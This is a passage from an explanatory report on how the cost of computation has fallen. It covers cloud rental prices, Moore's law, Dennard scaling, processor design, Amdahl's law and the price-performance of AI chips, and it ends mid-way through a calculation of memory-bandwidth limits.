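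The average halving time of 21 years after 2015 is probably too pessimistic because it includes the floating-point speed score, on which costs rose by about 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and the pandemic's chip shortages may have contributed to that rise. Without that score, the average is just under eight years.

The estimated rate of decline also depends on how much of the world's computing graphics processors did, which no one knows. If their share reached 5% by 2022, the cost of computation halved every 16 years after 2015. If it reached 50%, the cost halved every 3.6 years, almost the same rate as in the decade before.

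In *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, Hampton (2023) estimates that the cost of computing has fallen about a hundredfold since 2000 on conservative assumptions, compared with threefold in the official index. For ordinary processors, the average rates imply that the cost fell ninefold by 2005, another eightfold by 2015, and only another 20% by 2022.

### Rented computing

Many firms now rent computers by the hour from cloud providers, so rental prices are another way to check how far the cost of computing has fallen. These prices fell quickly at first, but according to Fortune (2016), Deutsche Bank analysts found that the frequent cuts had peaked in early 2014. They found that Amazon Web Services, the largest provider, then lowered its basic prices by 10 to 20% a year. After adjusting for faster hardware, Hampton found that the cloud services in her study cost less than a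 tenth of what they had a decade earlier.

The most recent series shows much less progress. *Cloudspecs*, a January 2026 conference paper by Steinert, Kuschewski and Leis, compares AWS machines released between 2015 and 2025 on the same benchmarks. Performance per dollar on SPEC's whole-number tests rose about threefold in ten years, whereas doubling every two years would have given a 32-fold gain. Without Graviton, Amazon's own line of processors, the gain was closer to twofold. On two database programs, performance per dollar rose 2 to 2.5-fold.

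To test whether AWS had simply kept the savings for itself, Steinert and colleagues looked at the server processors that AMD sold from 2017 to 2025. Performance per dollar at list prices had risen only 1.7-fold, so the stagnation isn't specific to the cloud. Rental prices still include a lot of profit or overhead, though. For basic machines, smaller providers charge as little as a fifth of what the three largest do, so a customer can save more by switching provider than by waiting ten years for better hardware.

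The threefold figure is somewhat too low as a measure of real progress. US prices in general rose by about a third over the decade, so the real gain was about fourfold, or one doubling every five years. Steinert and colleagues also used prices from October 2025, so their comparison misses earlier price cuts on the older machines. For example, AI Impacts recorded that the hourly price of a machine from the 2015 family used as the baseline fell from $1.17 to $0.62 between 2015 and 2017 for customers who paid three years in advance.

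Price cuts at AWS have become rare. Steinert and colleagues report that AWS has not lowered the standard hourly price of any machine since 2018. TechTarget, however, reports cuts of up to 45% in mid-2025 on some machines with Nvidia graphics processors. In January 2026, AWS then raised the price of a related service that lets customers reserve capacity in advance.

Together, these series give a rough total of 46 halvings in the cost of general-purpose computing between 1945 and 2025. That is one every 21 months, close to the commonly quoted two-year doubling. Nordhaus's rates imply about 41 of these halvings by 2006. Coyle and Hampton's average adds nearly three by 2015, and the AWS figures, corrected for inflation, add two more by 2025, so fewer than five came in the last 19 years. If costs had kept falling at the pace before 2006, computation on an ordinary processor would now be about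 300 times cheaper.

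## Why did processors keep getting faster, and what slowed them after about 2005?

Processors got faster mainly because manufacturers kept making transistors smaller. For about thirty years, a smaller transistor also switched faster and used less power. In the early 2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage without making transistors leak current. Faster chips would have overheated, so clock rates levelled off. The speed of a single program, which had grown by about 50% a year since the mid-1980s, grew by only about 3% in 2017.

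### From valves to integrated circuits

A transistor switches current inside a solid piece of semiconductor, without the hot filament that the EDSAC's valves needed, so it can be far smaller and use far less power. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, list four models of IBM's transistor-based System/360 from 1964. The fastest executed 567,000 instructions a second on commercial programs, about 870 times as many as the EDSAC, and cost $1.08 million.

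At first, manufacturers sold transistors separately, and customers soldered them together into circuits. Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, recalls that a silicon wafer in 1959 held about 200 transistors, of which perhaps 10% worked. An integrated circuit puts the transistors and their wiring on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments made the first one, and Fairchild Semiconductor, where Moore ran research, had the technology to make them practical. One of Fairchild's earliest had four transistors and six resistors.

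Many customers didn't want integrated circuits. Critics argued that if only 20% of transistors worked, a circuit with eight of them would work about one time in 400,000 (0.2⁸). That calculation assumes that transistors fail independently and that manufacturing won't improve. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) reported that ordinary integrated circuits already had yields comparable to those of single components. Robert Noyce, Moore's colleague at Fairchild, won over buyers by selling circuits for less than they would pay for the separate parts, and at first for less than the circuits cost to make.

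By 1971, a whole processor fitted on one chip. The first, Intel's 4004, had about 2,300 transistors and executed 92,000 instructions a second (González, 2018, *Trends in Processor Architecture*). It was 140 times as fast as the EDSAC and used half a watt instead of 12 kilowatts, although it handled only four bits at a time.

### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Moore's 1965 article was about the cost of each component on a chip. Adding components at first lowers that cost, because they share one piece of silicon and one package. Beyond a certain number, so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and that number had been doubling every year. Moore expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, which meant about 1,000 components in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

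According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore based this projection on a line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. The first point was a single transistor, and doubling that every year for sixteen years gives 65,536. Moore also checked that this many components would fit. With the precision available in 1965, they could sit two thousandths of an inch apart, so 65,000 would take up a quarter of a square inch.

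Other forecasts from the time didn't fit together. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalls a 1964 industry panel at which one executive predicted sales of 750 million logic gates (simple circuits that combine a few bits) a year. Another expected 250,000 gates on a wafer, and a third thought a finished wafer would cost $10. Together, these predictions meant that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. The wafer forecasts, which had sounded wild, turned out to be roughly right, but the sales forecast was far too low.

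Moore's own line held up well for ten years. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then worked out where the growth had come from:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| "Cleverness" in using the space | about 100 | 6.7 |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16 |

"Cleverness" mostly meant removing wasted space between components, and little was left to remove. Moore thought it could increase the number of components per chip by at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the number every 1.7 years, which Moore rounded to two years.

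Moore expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years only around 1980, because Intel was working on a very dense new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device. It failed as a product because radioactive traces in the packaging gave off particles that could wipe out several bits at once. The slowdown therefore began almost immediately.

Moore told a conference in 2003, "I never said 18 months," and credited the popular eighteen-month figure to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. House was estimating how fast processor performance would grow, and performance grew faster than the number of components. Moore's own data for Intel processors since 1971 showed performance doubling about every 20 months.

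Moore described his law as "really about economics", and nothing in physics requires a doubling every two years. Finished chips had long sold for roughly a billion dollars an acre, or about $25 per square centimetre, so a manufacturer that fitted more transistors into the same area could sell each transistor for less. By Moore's estimate, the average price of a transistor fell from about a dollar to a five-millionth of a dollar in 35 years, which is one halving every 19 months.

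The forecast also influenced the industry it described. Companies used to bring out a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years, each with twice the density of the last. Once they recognised the pattern, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of their competitors.

### Why smaller transistors could run faster on the same power

In the 1965 article, Moore also addressed heat, arguing that smaller circuits could run faster with the same power per unit of area. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) set out the rules for doing this, now known as Dennard scaling.

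A transistor in a processor has a gate that turns a current on or off. To switch the next transistor, it has to charge that transistor's gate and the wire leading to it. How much charge they hold at a given voltage is their capacitance. The power this uses is:

power = capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

Suppose engineers divide the voltage and every dimension of the transistor, including the thickness of the insulation under the gate, by the same factor k.

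- Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so the capacitance falls by k.
- The charge needed to switch is capacitance times voltage, so it falls by k². The current that delivers it falls by k. Switching therefore takes 1/k of the time, and the clock can run k times as fast.
- The power of each transistor changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, which is 1/k².
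- Each transistor takes up 1/k² of the area, so k² times as many fit on the chip. The power per unit of area stays the same.

A typical generation shrinks dimensions to about 0.7 of their previous size, so k is about 1.4. The same area then holds twice as many transistors, which run 1.4 times as fast, and uses the same power. After five generations, that area would hold 32 times as many transistors, running 5.7 times as fast.

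If the voltage stays fixed, the transistors still get smaller and faster, but the power of each one no longer falls. The lower capacitance and the higher clock rate cancel out. With k² times as many transistors, power per area rises by k²:

| | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × k² | × k² |
| Clock rate | × k | × k |
| Energy per switch | ÷ k³ | ÷ k |
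| Power per transistor | ÷ k² | unchanged |
| Power per area | unchanged | × k² |

After five generations at a fixed voltage, a chip that used 100 watts would use 3,200 watts at the same size. If the clock rate also stayed fixed, the chip would still use 570 watts, because power per area would rise by a factor of k (about 1.4) each generation.

Dennard and colleagues tested their rules by building transistors at two scales, the smaller with one-fifth the dimensions of the larger (k = 5). When they multiplied the smaller device's voltages and currents by five, its curves nearly matched the larger one's. They thought the exact match in current was partly luck, because they weren't certain of the devices' dimensions.

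Their paper also pointed out that the wiring wouldn't improve. A thinner wire has more resistance, which cancels the benefit of its shorter length, so signals on it don't get faster when the transistors do. The small current that flows through a transistor when it is off wouldn't improve either.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

The industry never followed Dennard's rules exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, traces microprocessor voltages from the 1980s to the early 2000s. Manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts for four generations, partly so that new chips would work with existing equipment. The higher voltage was practical because they had moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws current only briefly when it switches, which cut power about tenfold. From the mid-1990s they lowered the voltage roughly in proportion to the size of the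 chip's features. These proportional reductions ended at the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s, when the supply was a little above 1 volt.

Power density rose thirtyfold over those years, even though voltage fell during the second half. Designers had been doubling the clock rate every generation by giving the processor less to do in each cycle, while Dennard's rules allowed only a factor of 1.4. As a result, many chips were already close to the limit of their cooling when voltages stopped falling.

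The voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold it should be off, but heat gives electrons a range of energies, and a few always have enough to get through. This leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. According to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), it increases tenfold for about every 100 millivolts the threshold is lowered, at a chip's working temperature. At that rate, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts makes a transistor leak a hundred times as much.

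Smaller dimensions don't help, because the spread of electron energies depends only on temperature. In 1974 Dennard and colleagues considered dividing the temperature by k too. For k = 5, that would have meant cooling a chip from room temperature to about −213 °C. The cooling would also have changed how easily current flows through silicon, which would have upset the other rules.

Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold doesn't work well either. A transistor's speed depends on how much current it carries when on, which depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. As the two get closer, the chip slows down sharply. Horowitz and colleagues concluded that designers had to choose both voltages together to balance speed and power. At the best balance, leakage power is around 30% of switching power. Designers of fast chips therefore accepted high leakage deliberately,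 because a higher threshold would have required a higher supply voltage to reach the same speed, and more power in total.

The insulation under the gate was also near its limit. By 2003 it was about two nanometres thick, or a few layers of molecules, and electrons were leaking through it. Engineers solved this problem with new materials. An experimental insulator that Moore described in 2003 could be thicker and still control the transistor better, and it reduced this leakage a hundredfold. But changing the insulator doesn't change the energies of the electrons, so the limit on the threshold remained.

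Researchers date the end of Dennard scaling differently, depending on what they measure. Horowitz and colleagues tracked supply voltages and saw the change at the 130-nanometre generation. Hennessy and Patterson used modelled power per unit of area, which kept improving for a few years after voltages had nearly levelled off. They put the main slowdown in 2007 and say that the scaling had almost stopped by 2012.

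The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors would eventually have melted. Transistor counts kept growing after 2007, but designers had to stop raising clock rates and could no longer run every part of a chip at full speed.

### How designers turned transistors into speed

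Faster switching explains only part of the gain in speed. Designers also had to find uses for the extra transistors. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, gives rough factors for about forty years of microprocessors:

| Change | Approximate gain |
|---|---|
| Words from 8 to 64 bits | 4 |
| From 4–10 cycles per instruction to 4 or more instructions per cycle | 10–20 |
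| From 1 core to 32 | 32 |
| Clock rate from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz | 1,300 |

These factors multiply to between 1.7 and 3.4 million. Hennessy's overall estimate, based on growth of 40% a year, is about a million. The factors are rounded, and few programs benefit fully from all of them.

Going from 8 to 64 bits counts as a gain of only four here, presumably because many numbers in ordinary programs are small.

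The gains in instructions per cycle began with simpler instructions. Processors of the 1970s, like the VAX, had many complicated instructions, and ran a small built-in program to carry out each one. Researchers found that 20% of the VAX's instructions accounted for 60% of this built-in code but only 0.2% of the running time. In the early 1980s, Patterson's group at Berkeley and Hennessy's at Stanford designed chips with only simple instructions. A chip of the older type executed about 25% fewer instructions for the same program, but each took five or six times as many cycles, so the simple chips were about four times as fast.

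Designers also turned the memory that had held the processor's built-in code into a cache, which kept recently used instructions where the processor could fetch them quickly. Data caches followed the same principle. Both kinds work because programs tend to reuse the same instructions and data.

Simple instructions also made pipelining easier. A pipeline works like an assembly line, in which one part of the processor fetches an instruction, the next decodes it, another does the arithmetic, and so on. With five stages, the processor works on five instructions at once and can finish one every cycle. By the early 2000s many processors had 15 or more stages, each doing less work, so the clock could run faster.

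Designers then built several pipelines side by side. A processor that starts four instructions per cycle and has 15 stages can have 60 instructions in progress. These instructions have to be independent of each other, because one that needs another's result must wait for it. Instruction-level parallelism is the supply of independent instructions within a program.

Between 1986 and about 2002, these methods and faster transistors together raised performance by about 50% a year, enough to make a program run about 650 times as fast after sixteen years. At the rate of about 22% a year seen before the mid-1980s, it would have run only about 24 times as fast. Clock rates rose by almost 40% a year in the faster period, so most of the gain came from faster clocks. Much of that rise came from longer pipelines rather than faster transistors.

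### Wrong guesses and wasted work

About a quarter of the instructions in a typical program are branches, where the program continues in one of two places depending on an earlier result. With 60 instructions in progress, about 15 are branches. The outcome of a branch is often not yet available when the processor has to fetch the next instruction. Waiting would leave the pipeline empty, so the processor predicts the outcome from past outcomes and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, it discards everything it did after that branch and starts again from there.

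Hennessy and Patterson calculate that a processor must predict each branch correctly 99.3% of the time to waste work no more than 10% of the time, because the chance of getting all 15 predictions right is then 0.993¹⁵, or 90%. With 95% accuracy per branch, that chance falls to 46%.

In tests on an Intel Core i7, wrong guesses made the chip throw away 19% of the instructions it carried out across twelve programs, with a range of 1% to 39% for individual programs. The share of energy wasted is larger, because the chip also has to restore its earlier state after every wrong guess.

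Pollack's rule, named after the Intel engineer Fred Pollack, is a rule of thumb that a core's performance grows roughly with the square root of its complexity, while its power use grows in direct proportion. Doubling a core's complexity therefore makes it about 1.4 times as fast for twice the power. While Dennard scaling lasted, transistors needed less and less energy to switch, which made up for this inefficiency. Once it ended, a design that was slightly faster but used much more power was no longer worth building.

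Intel and Hewlett-Packard tried to avoid the problem with a processor called Itanium. They left the search for independent instructions to the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions, rather than having the chip do it while a program ran. This worked for regular scientific calculations, in which the order of events is easy to predict. But ordinary programs have less predictable branches and memory delays, and nobody managed to write compilers that handled them well.

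### Many cores and Amdahl's law

Under Pollack's rule, adding a second core of the same design uses transistors better than doubling the size of one core. The second core doubles power consumption, but it can also double the amount of work done. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) recounts that Intel dropped a single-core design in May 2004 and turned to chips with several cores.

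Several slow cores can also use less power than one fast one. Two cores at half the clock rate can do the same work as one core at the full rate, and the lower clock rate allows a lower voltage. If the voltage falls by 20%, power falls by 36%, because power depends on the square of the voltage. The savings run out as the supply voltage gets close to the transistors' threshold voltage.

In 2006 Dennard and colleagues projected that two more generations of shrinking would allow four times as many processors on a chip for the same total power, each 32% faster. Under the original scaling rules, each would have been twice as fast. Even the 32% gain depended on solving several manufacturing problems, including variation in threshold voltage between transistors.

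But extra cores help only if a program can divide its work among them, and programmers now had to arrange this themselves. The computer designer Gene Amdahl had pointed out the limit in the 1960s. Suppose that a fraction s of a program's running time on one core consists of steps that must happen one after another. The remaining 1 − s can spread evenly over n cores and takes (1 − s)/n of the time. Then:

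speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With 1% serial work and 64 cores, the speed-up is 1 / (0.01 + 0.99/64), or about 39. (Hennessy and Patterson give about 35 for the same case, but the formula gives 39.) With an unlimited number of cores, the speed-up approaches 1/s:

| Serial share | 4 cores | 16 cores | 64 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39 | 100 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 9.1 | 15 | 20 |
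| 10% | 3.1 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 10 |

A program with 10% serial work runs only 37% faster on 64 cores than on 16. If the idle cores stay switched on, the 64-core chip uses four times as much power.

Amdahl's formula assumes that the program and its data stay the same size, so the speedup it predicts from adding cores is too low for some uses. A larger picture or set of equations usually adds much more parallel work than serial work, so the serial fraction s falls as the problem grows. A server that handles requests from thousands of separate users has little serial work to begin with. The formula also leaves out the time that cores spend exchanging data and waiting for each other, which makes the predicted speedup too high.

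The end of Dennard scaling also limits how many cores a chip can run at once. Hennessy cites an Intel server processor with 24 cores and a power limit of 165 watts. A single core can run at 3.4 gigahertz, but running all 24 at that speed would take about 255 watts, so together they run at 2.2 gigahertz. Hennessy estimated that a future 64-core chip would need 365 watts at its full speed of 6 gigahertz and 250 watts at 4 gigahertz. With a limit of 180 watts, only 46 of its cores could run at 4 gigahertz, and the unused part of the chip would be what engineers call "dark silicon".

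### How much progress has slowed

The growth rates for microprocessors fall into three periods:

| Period | Speed of a single program | Clock rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% a year | under 15% a year |
| 1986 to about 2003 | about 50% a year | almost 40% a year |
| From about 2003 to the late 2010s | slowing to about 3% a year | under 2% a year |

The 3% figure comes from Patterson (2018), in *A new golden age for computer architecture*, and measures improvement over a single year. At that rate, speed takes 23 years to double. A single year is an unreliable measure of a trend, and estimates for the years after 2004 vary widely. Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted growth of 19% a year and later put the actual figure closer to 5%. A graph from Chuck Moore of AMD suggested that single-core performance had started to fall. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* describes both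 the 5% figure and the AMD graph as a little low.

Clock rates have risen slightly faster in recent years. AMD's top mainstream desktop processor reached 4.7 gigahertz in 2019 and 5.7 in 2024, rising about 4% a year. The 2024 chip's clock is only 1.8 times as fast as that of the 3.2-gigahertz Pentium 4 of 2003. If clock rates had kept growing as they did in the 1990s, they would have passed 3,000 gigahertz by 2024.

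Test results from users' computers are more recent, though they measure whole processors rather than single cores. Tom's Hardware's *PassMark sees the first yearly drop in average CPU performance* (2025) reports that the average PassMark score of Windows computers fell in 2025 for the first time since the series began in 2004. Laptop scores fell by 3.4%. The average depends on which computers people test, so a shift towards cheaper machines would lower it even if new processors were no slower than old ones. The 2025 figures also covered only the first two months of the year (TechSpot, 2025).

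Growth in transistor counts has slowed less than growth in clock rates. Hennessy and Patterson compared the density of Intel's processors with Moore's 1975 forecast of a doubling every two years. By 2018, density was about one-fifteenth of the forecast. If Intel was still on schedule in 2000, density doubled only about every three and a half years after that. The comparison covers only Intel, which was then years late with a new manufacturing process, so the rest of the industry may have fallen less far behind. But the slowdown is not limited to Intel, as Fortune (2024) also reports that the number of transistors on a chip no longer doubles every two years.

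The starting date of 2000 is open to question. Moore reported in 2003 that new generations were arriving every two years instead of every three. However, Horowitz and colleagues found that chips had recently stopped growing in area. In 1975, Moore had still counted on larger chips as one of two sources of growth. Without that growth in area, the number of transistors per chip could grow more slowly even while transistors shrank faster.

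With power limited, a chip can do more only by using less energy for each operation. General-purpose processors use far more energy than the arithmetic itself needs. In Hennessy's breakdown of the energy a processor uses to multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers, the multiplication takes about 8%. Control, which includes deciding which instructions to run and when, takes 60%, and most of the rest is used to fetch the instruction and move the numbers. A chip that applies one instruction to many numbers at once spreads this overhead over all of them, which is why specialised chips for graphics and AI kept improving quickly after ordinary processors had slowed down.

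## Are the chips used for AI still getting cheaper per operation?

AI chips kept getting cheaper per operation until at least the end of 2025. The peak speed that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years since 2007, and perhaps slightly faster since 2023. Part of the gain comes from using fewer bits per number, which can't go much further. The speed at which chips read their memory has improved far less per dollar. In 2026, memory prices rose about fourfold, and rents for AI chips went up instead of down.

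### Why AI suits chips with thousands of small units

Most of the computation in an AI model is matrix multiplication. A layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list, in which each entry is a weighted sum of the inputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, and each weight needs one multiplication and one addition. None of the 4,096 sums depends on another, so thousands of arithmetic units can work on them at once. The order of the steps stays the same whatever the numbers are, so the chip doesn't need to predict branches.

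Graphics processors already worked this way, because they had to compute the colours of millions of independent pixels. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia adapted them. An H100 has up to 16,896 cores for 32-bit arithmetic, in groups that carry out the same instruction on different numbers. The full design has 18,432 cores, and the spares let Nvidia sell chips with a few defects.

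Since 2017 Nvidia has added matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores, to its chips. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per cycle. Each of the first matrix units could multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and add a third in one cycle, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Each number in the first two matrices is used in four of those multiplications, so the chip fetches less data for the same amount of arithmetic.

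Lower precision is the other big source of speed. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and the circuit that multiplies it is smaller, so more of these circuits fit on a chip. On Nvidia's matrix units, halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Neural networks still work well despite the rounding because small errors in a sum of thousands of terms mostly cancel out. Nvidia introduced 16-bit hardware in 2016, a year before the matrix units, and the two together made 16-bit arithmetic about ten times as fast.

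### What buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

The most recent estimate of price-performance comes from Epoch AI, which in 2026 analysed sales of 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and two Chinese companies. For each quarter, it divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by the amount that buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of each chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of each chip × units sold)

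A chip that sells in large numbers therefore counts for more than one that few people buy. Performance means bit-operations per second, which is peak speed times bits per number. The H100 delivers 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar at its 2025 price.

The average rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² in late 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. An exponential curve fitted to all twelve quarters grows by 49% a year (90% interval 36 to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Between the first and last quarters, growth averaged 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because the series was flat at first and then rose steeply, so the curve starts well below the first quarter's actual value.

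Epoch AI's quarterly figures show where the jump came from:

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Share of spending on GB200 and GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Late 2023 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Late 2024 | 1.3 | 20% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2.0 | 60% |
| Late 2025 | 2.3 | 79% |

Two of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, offer 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. Average performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The data cover only one such switch, so the fitted growth rate depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen.

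However, a longer comparison gives the same rate. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, but it has roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years, or 49% a year.

In Epoch AI's comparison, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, far more than any Nvidia chip, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times. Much of this advantage arises because Epoch AI values each chip at what it cost its owner. A company that buys an H100 pays Nvidia's profit margin, while Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay only the production cost plus a manufacturing partner's margin, which is usually smaller. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, its maker gets four times as much performance per dollar as a customer does from the same hardware.

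This accounting affects the level of the series more than its growth. Counting only Nvidia's A100, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300, performance per dollar rose 2.8-fold over the three years, compared with 2.5-fold for all chips.

It isn't clear that progress has sped up. In 2022 Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit performance per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years. It doubled every 2.07 years for the 26 models used in important machine-learning papers, and every 2.95 years for the best-value model of each month. Epoch AI considered 2.5 years the most reliable figure because laboratories had been moving to better chips, which would make the machine-learning trend look faster than the hardware trend. The estimates are also very uncertain. The interval for machine-learning chips was 1.5 to 3.1 years in the 2022 estimate and is 1.4 to 2.3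 years in the 2026 one, so the two could easily describe the same trend.

### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

Del Sozzo and colleagues looked at a single product line over a longer period. They collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each measure:

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
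| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years |
| Power | 5% | 15 years |

Speed and price combine into price-performance by subtracting their doublings per year. For 16-bit arithmetic:

1 ÷ 1.43 − 1 ÷ 5.03 = 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 doublings a year

That is one doubling every 2.0 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues also fitted performance per dollar directly and got growth of 41% a year, which gives the same doubling time. For 32-bit arithmetic, the subtraction gives a doubling every 2.5 years, as does their direct estimate of 31% a year. This agreement is a useful check because the direct estimate leaves out about a third of the chips, for which they couldn't find launch prices.

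The prices aren't adjusted for inflation. US prices rose by about 2.5% a year over the period, so the real growth for 16-bit arithmetic was about 44% a year, well within Epoch AI's interval.

Earlier work by Epoch AI found much slower growth in 16-bit speed, 36% a year instead of 62%. It covered about 170 devices, many of them rarely used for AI, and tracked matrix units separately from ordinary cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the two in one series because they share the limited space on the chip. Combining them makes sense for measuring how much AI work a chip can do, but the one-time introduction of matrix units then raises the estimated growth rate for the whole period.

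The estimated rate of decline depends on whether the data begin before or after chips gained matrix units. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of when it becomes cheaper to generate an AI image again than to keep it on a disk, found that the cost of 16-bit arithmetic fell by 30% a year, halving every 1.9 years. Its data begin with the P100, which had no matrix units. Its successor, the V100 of 2017, had them. From the V100 to the B200 of 2024, the cost fell from $92 to $18 per trillion operations a second, which is only 21% a year, or a halving about every three years.

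Even the 32-bit series includes lower-precision arithmetic. Since 2020, Nvidia's matrix units have accepted 32-bit numbers but rounded them to 19 bits before multiplying. Del Sozzo and colleagues count these multiplications as 32-bit operations.

The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips, used for high-precision arithmetic, peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen. The B300 of 2025 has very few 64-bit units left. AMD's top chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64-bit arithmetic, but the B300 is seven times as fast as AMD's chip at 32-bit. A weather forecaster and an AI company would therefore measure very different progress between 2022 and 2025.

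### Huang's law and the shrinking number

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has claimed much faster growth. Under the original form of "Huang's law", graphics processors improve 25-fold every five years, doubling every 1.1 years. Epoch AI's 2022 data didn't support this, since chip speeds in its dataset had doubled only every 2.3 years.

At a trade show in 2024, Nvidia presented a new version, a thousandfold gain in eight years. It compared the P100 of 2016, with 19 trillion operations a second, to the B200 of 2024, with 20,000 trillion. But the P100's operations used 16-bit numbers and the B200's used 4-bit ones. The B200's figure also assumes that half the numbers in one of the matrices are zeros, in a fixed pattern that lets the chip skip them. And the B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon that work as one chip. The thousandfold gain splits up as follows:

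| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4 | 2 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1 |
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | 2 | 1 |
| Everything else, including matrix units | 66 | 6 |

Without the first two rows, speed grew 132-fold, doubling every 1.1 years. The original Huang's law therefore holds for the raw speed of these two chips. Over nearly the same period, the typical buyer gained much less because prices also rose.

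Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law rests on only five chips and mixes different levels of precision. They estimate that the law implies growth of 138% a year, compared with 73% for their own fastest series. They are mainly concerned about using it for forecasts, because chip designers cannot keep halving the number of bits.

If an AI model gives equally good answers with 4-bit weights, it costs less to run, and for whoever runs it that gain is as real as any other. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. Converting a model to such short numbers takes extra computation and makes it somewhat less accurate, and a method that works for one kind of model may not work for another.

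Zheng and colleagues' figures suggest how much of the trend depends on lower precision. When they priced each chip at the lowest precision its matrix units supported, the cost per operation fell by 41% a year instead of 30%. The difference is equivalent to halving the number of bits about every four years. Going from four bits to one takes only two more halvings, so if Nvidia kept to that schedule, the gain would run out around 2032, and most likely sooner, because a one-bit weight can express only two values.

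Epoch AI measures chip performance in bit-operations, multiplying operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. This removes most of the apparent gain from using shorter numbers, since a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. The GB300 is an exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues list its close relative, the B300, at 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second but only 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones. That is 56,000 trillion bit-operations a second for 4-bit numbers and 36,000 trillion for 8-bit. Epoch AI's statement that the GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 fits only the 4-bit score.

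At 8 bits, the GB300 would deliver less performance per dollar than the earlier GB200. Average performance per dollar in late 2025 would then be about twice that of early 2023, instead of two and a half times. This suggests that roughly a quarter of the growth Epoch AI measured, counted in doublings, came from 4-bit arithmetic on a single chip model.

### How memory limits the speed that chips achieve

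All of these figures are peak speeds. A chip reaches its peak only if data arrive fast enough to keep it busy, so:

achievable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

The B200 can do at most 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read about 8 trillion bytes a second from memory. It therefore has to do about 280 operations with every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units fully busy.

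A language model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each needs 140 gigabytes to store them, which fits in the B200's 192 gigabytes of memory. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip has to fetch every weight once and do one multiplication and one addition with it.

- The arithmetic is 140 billion operations, which takes 0.06 milliseconds at peak speed.
- Fetching 140 billion bytes takes 17.5 milliseconds.

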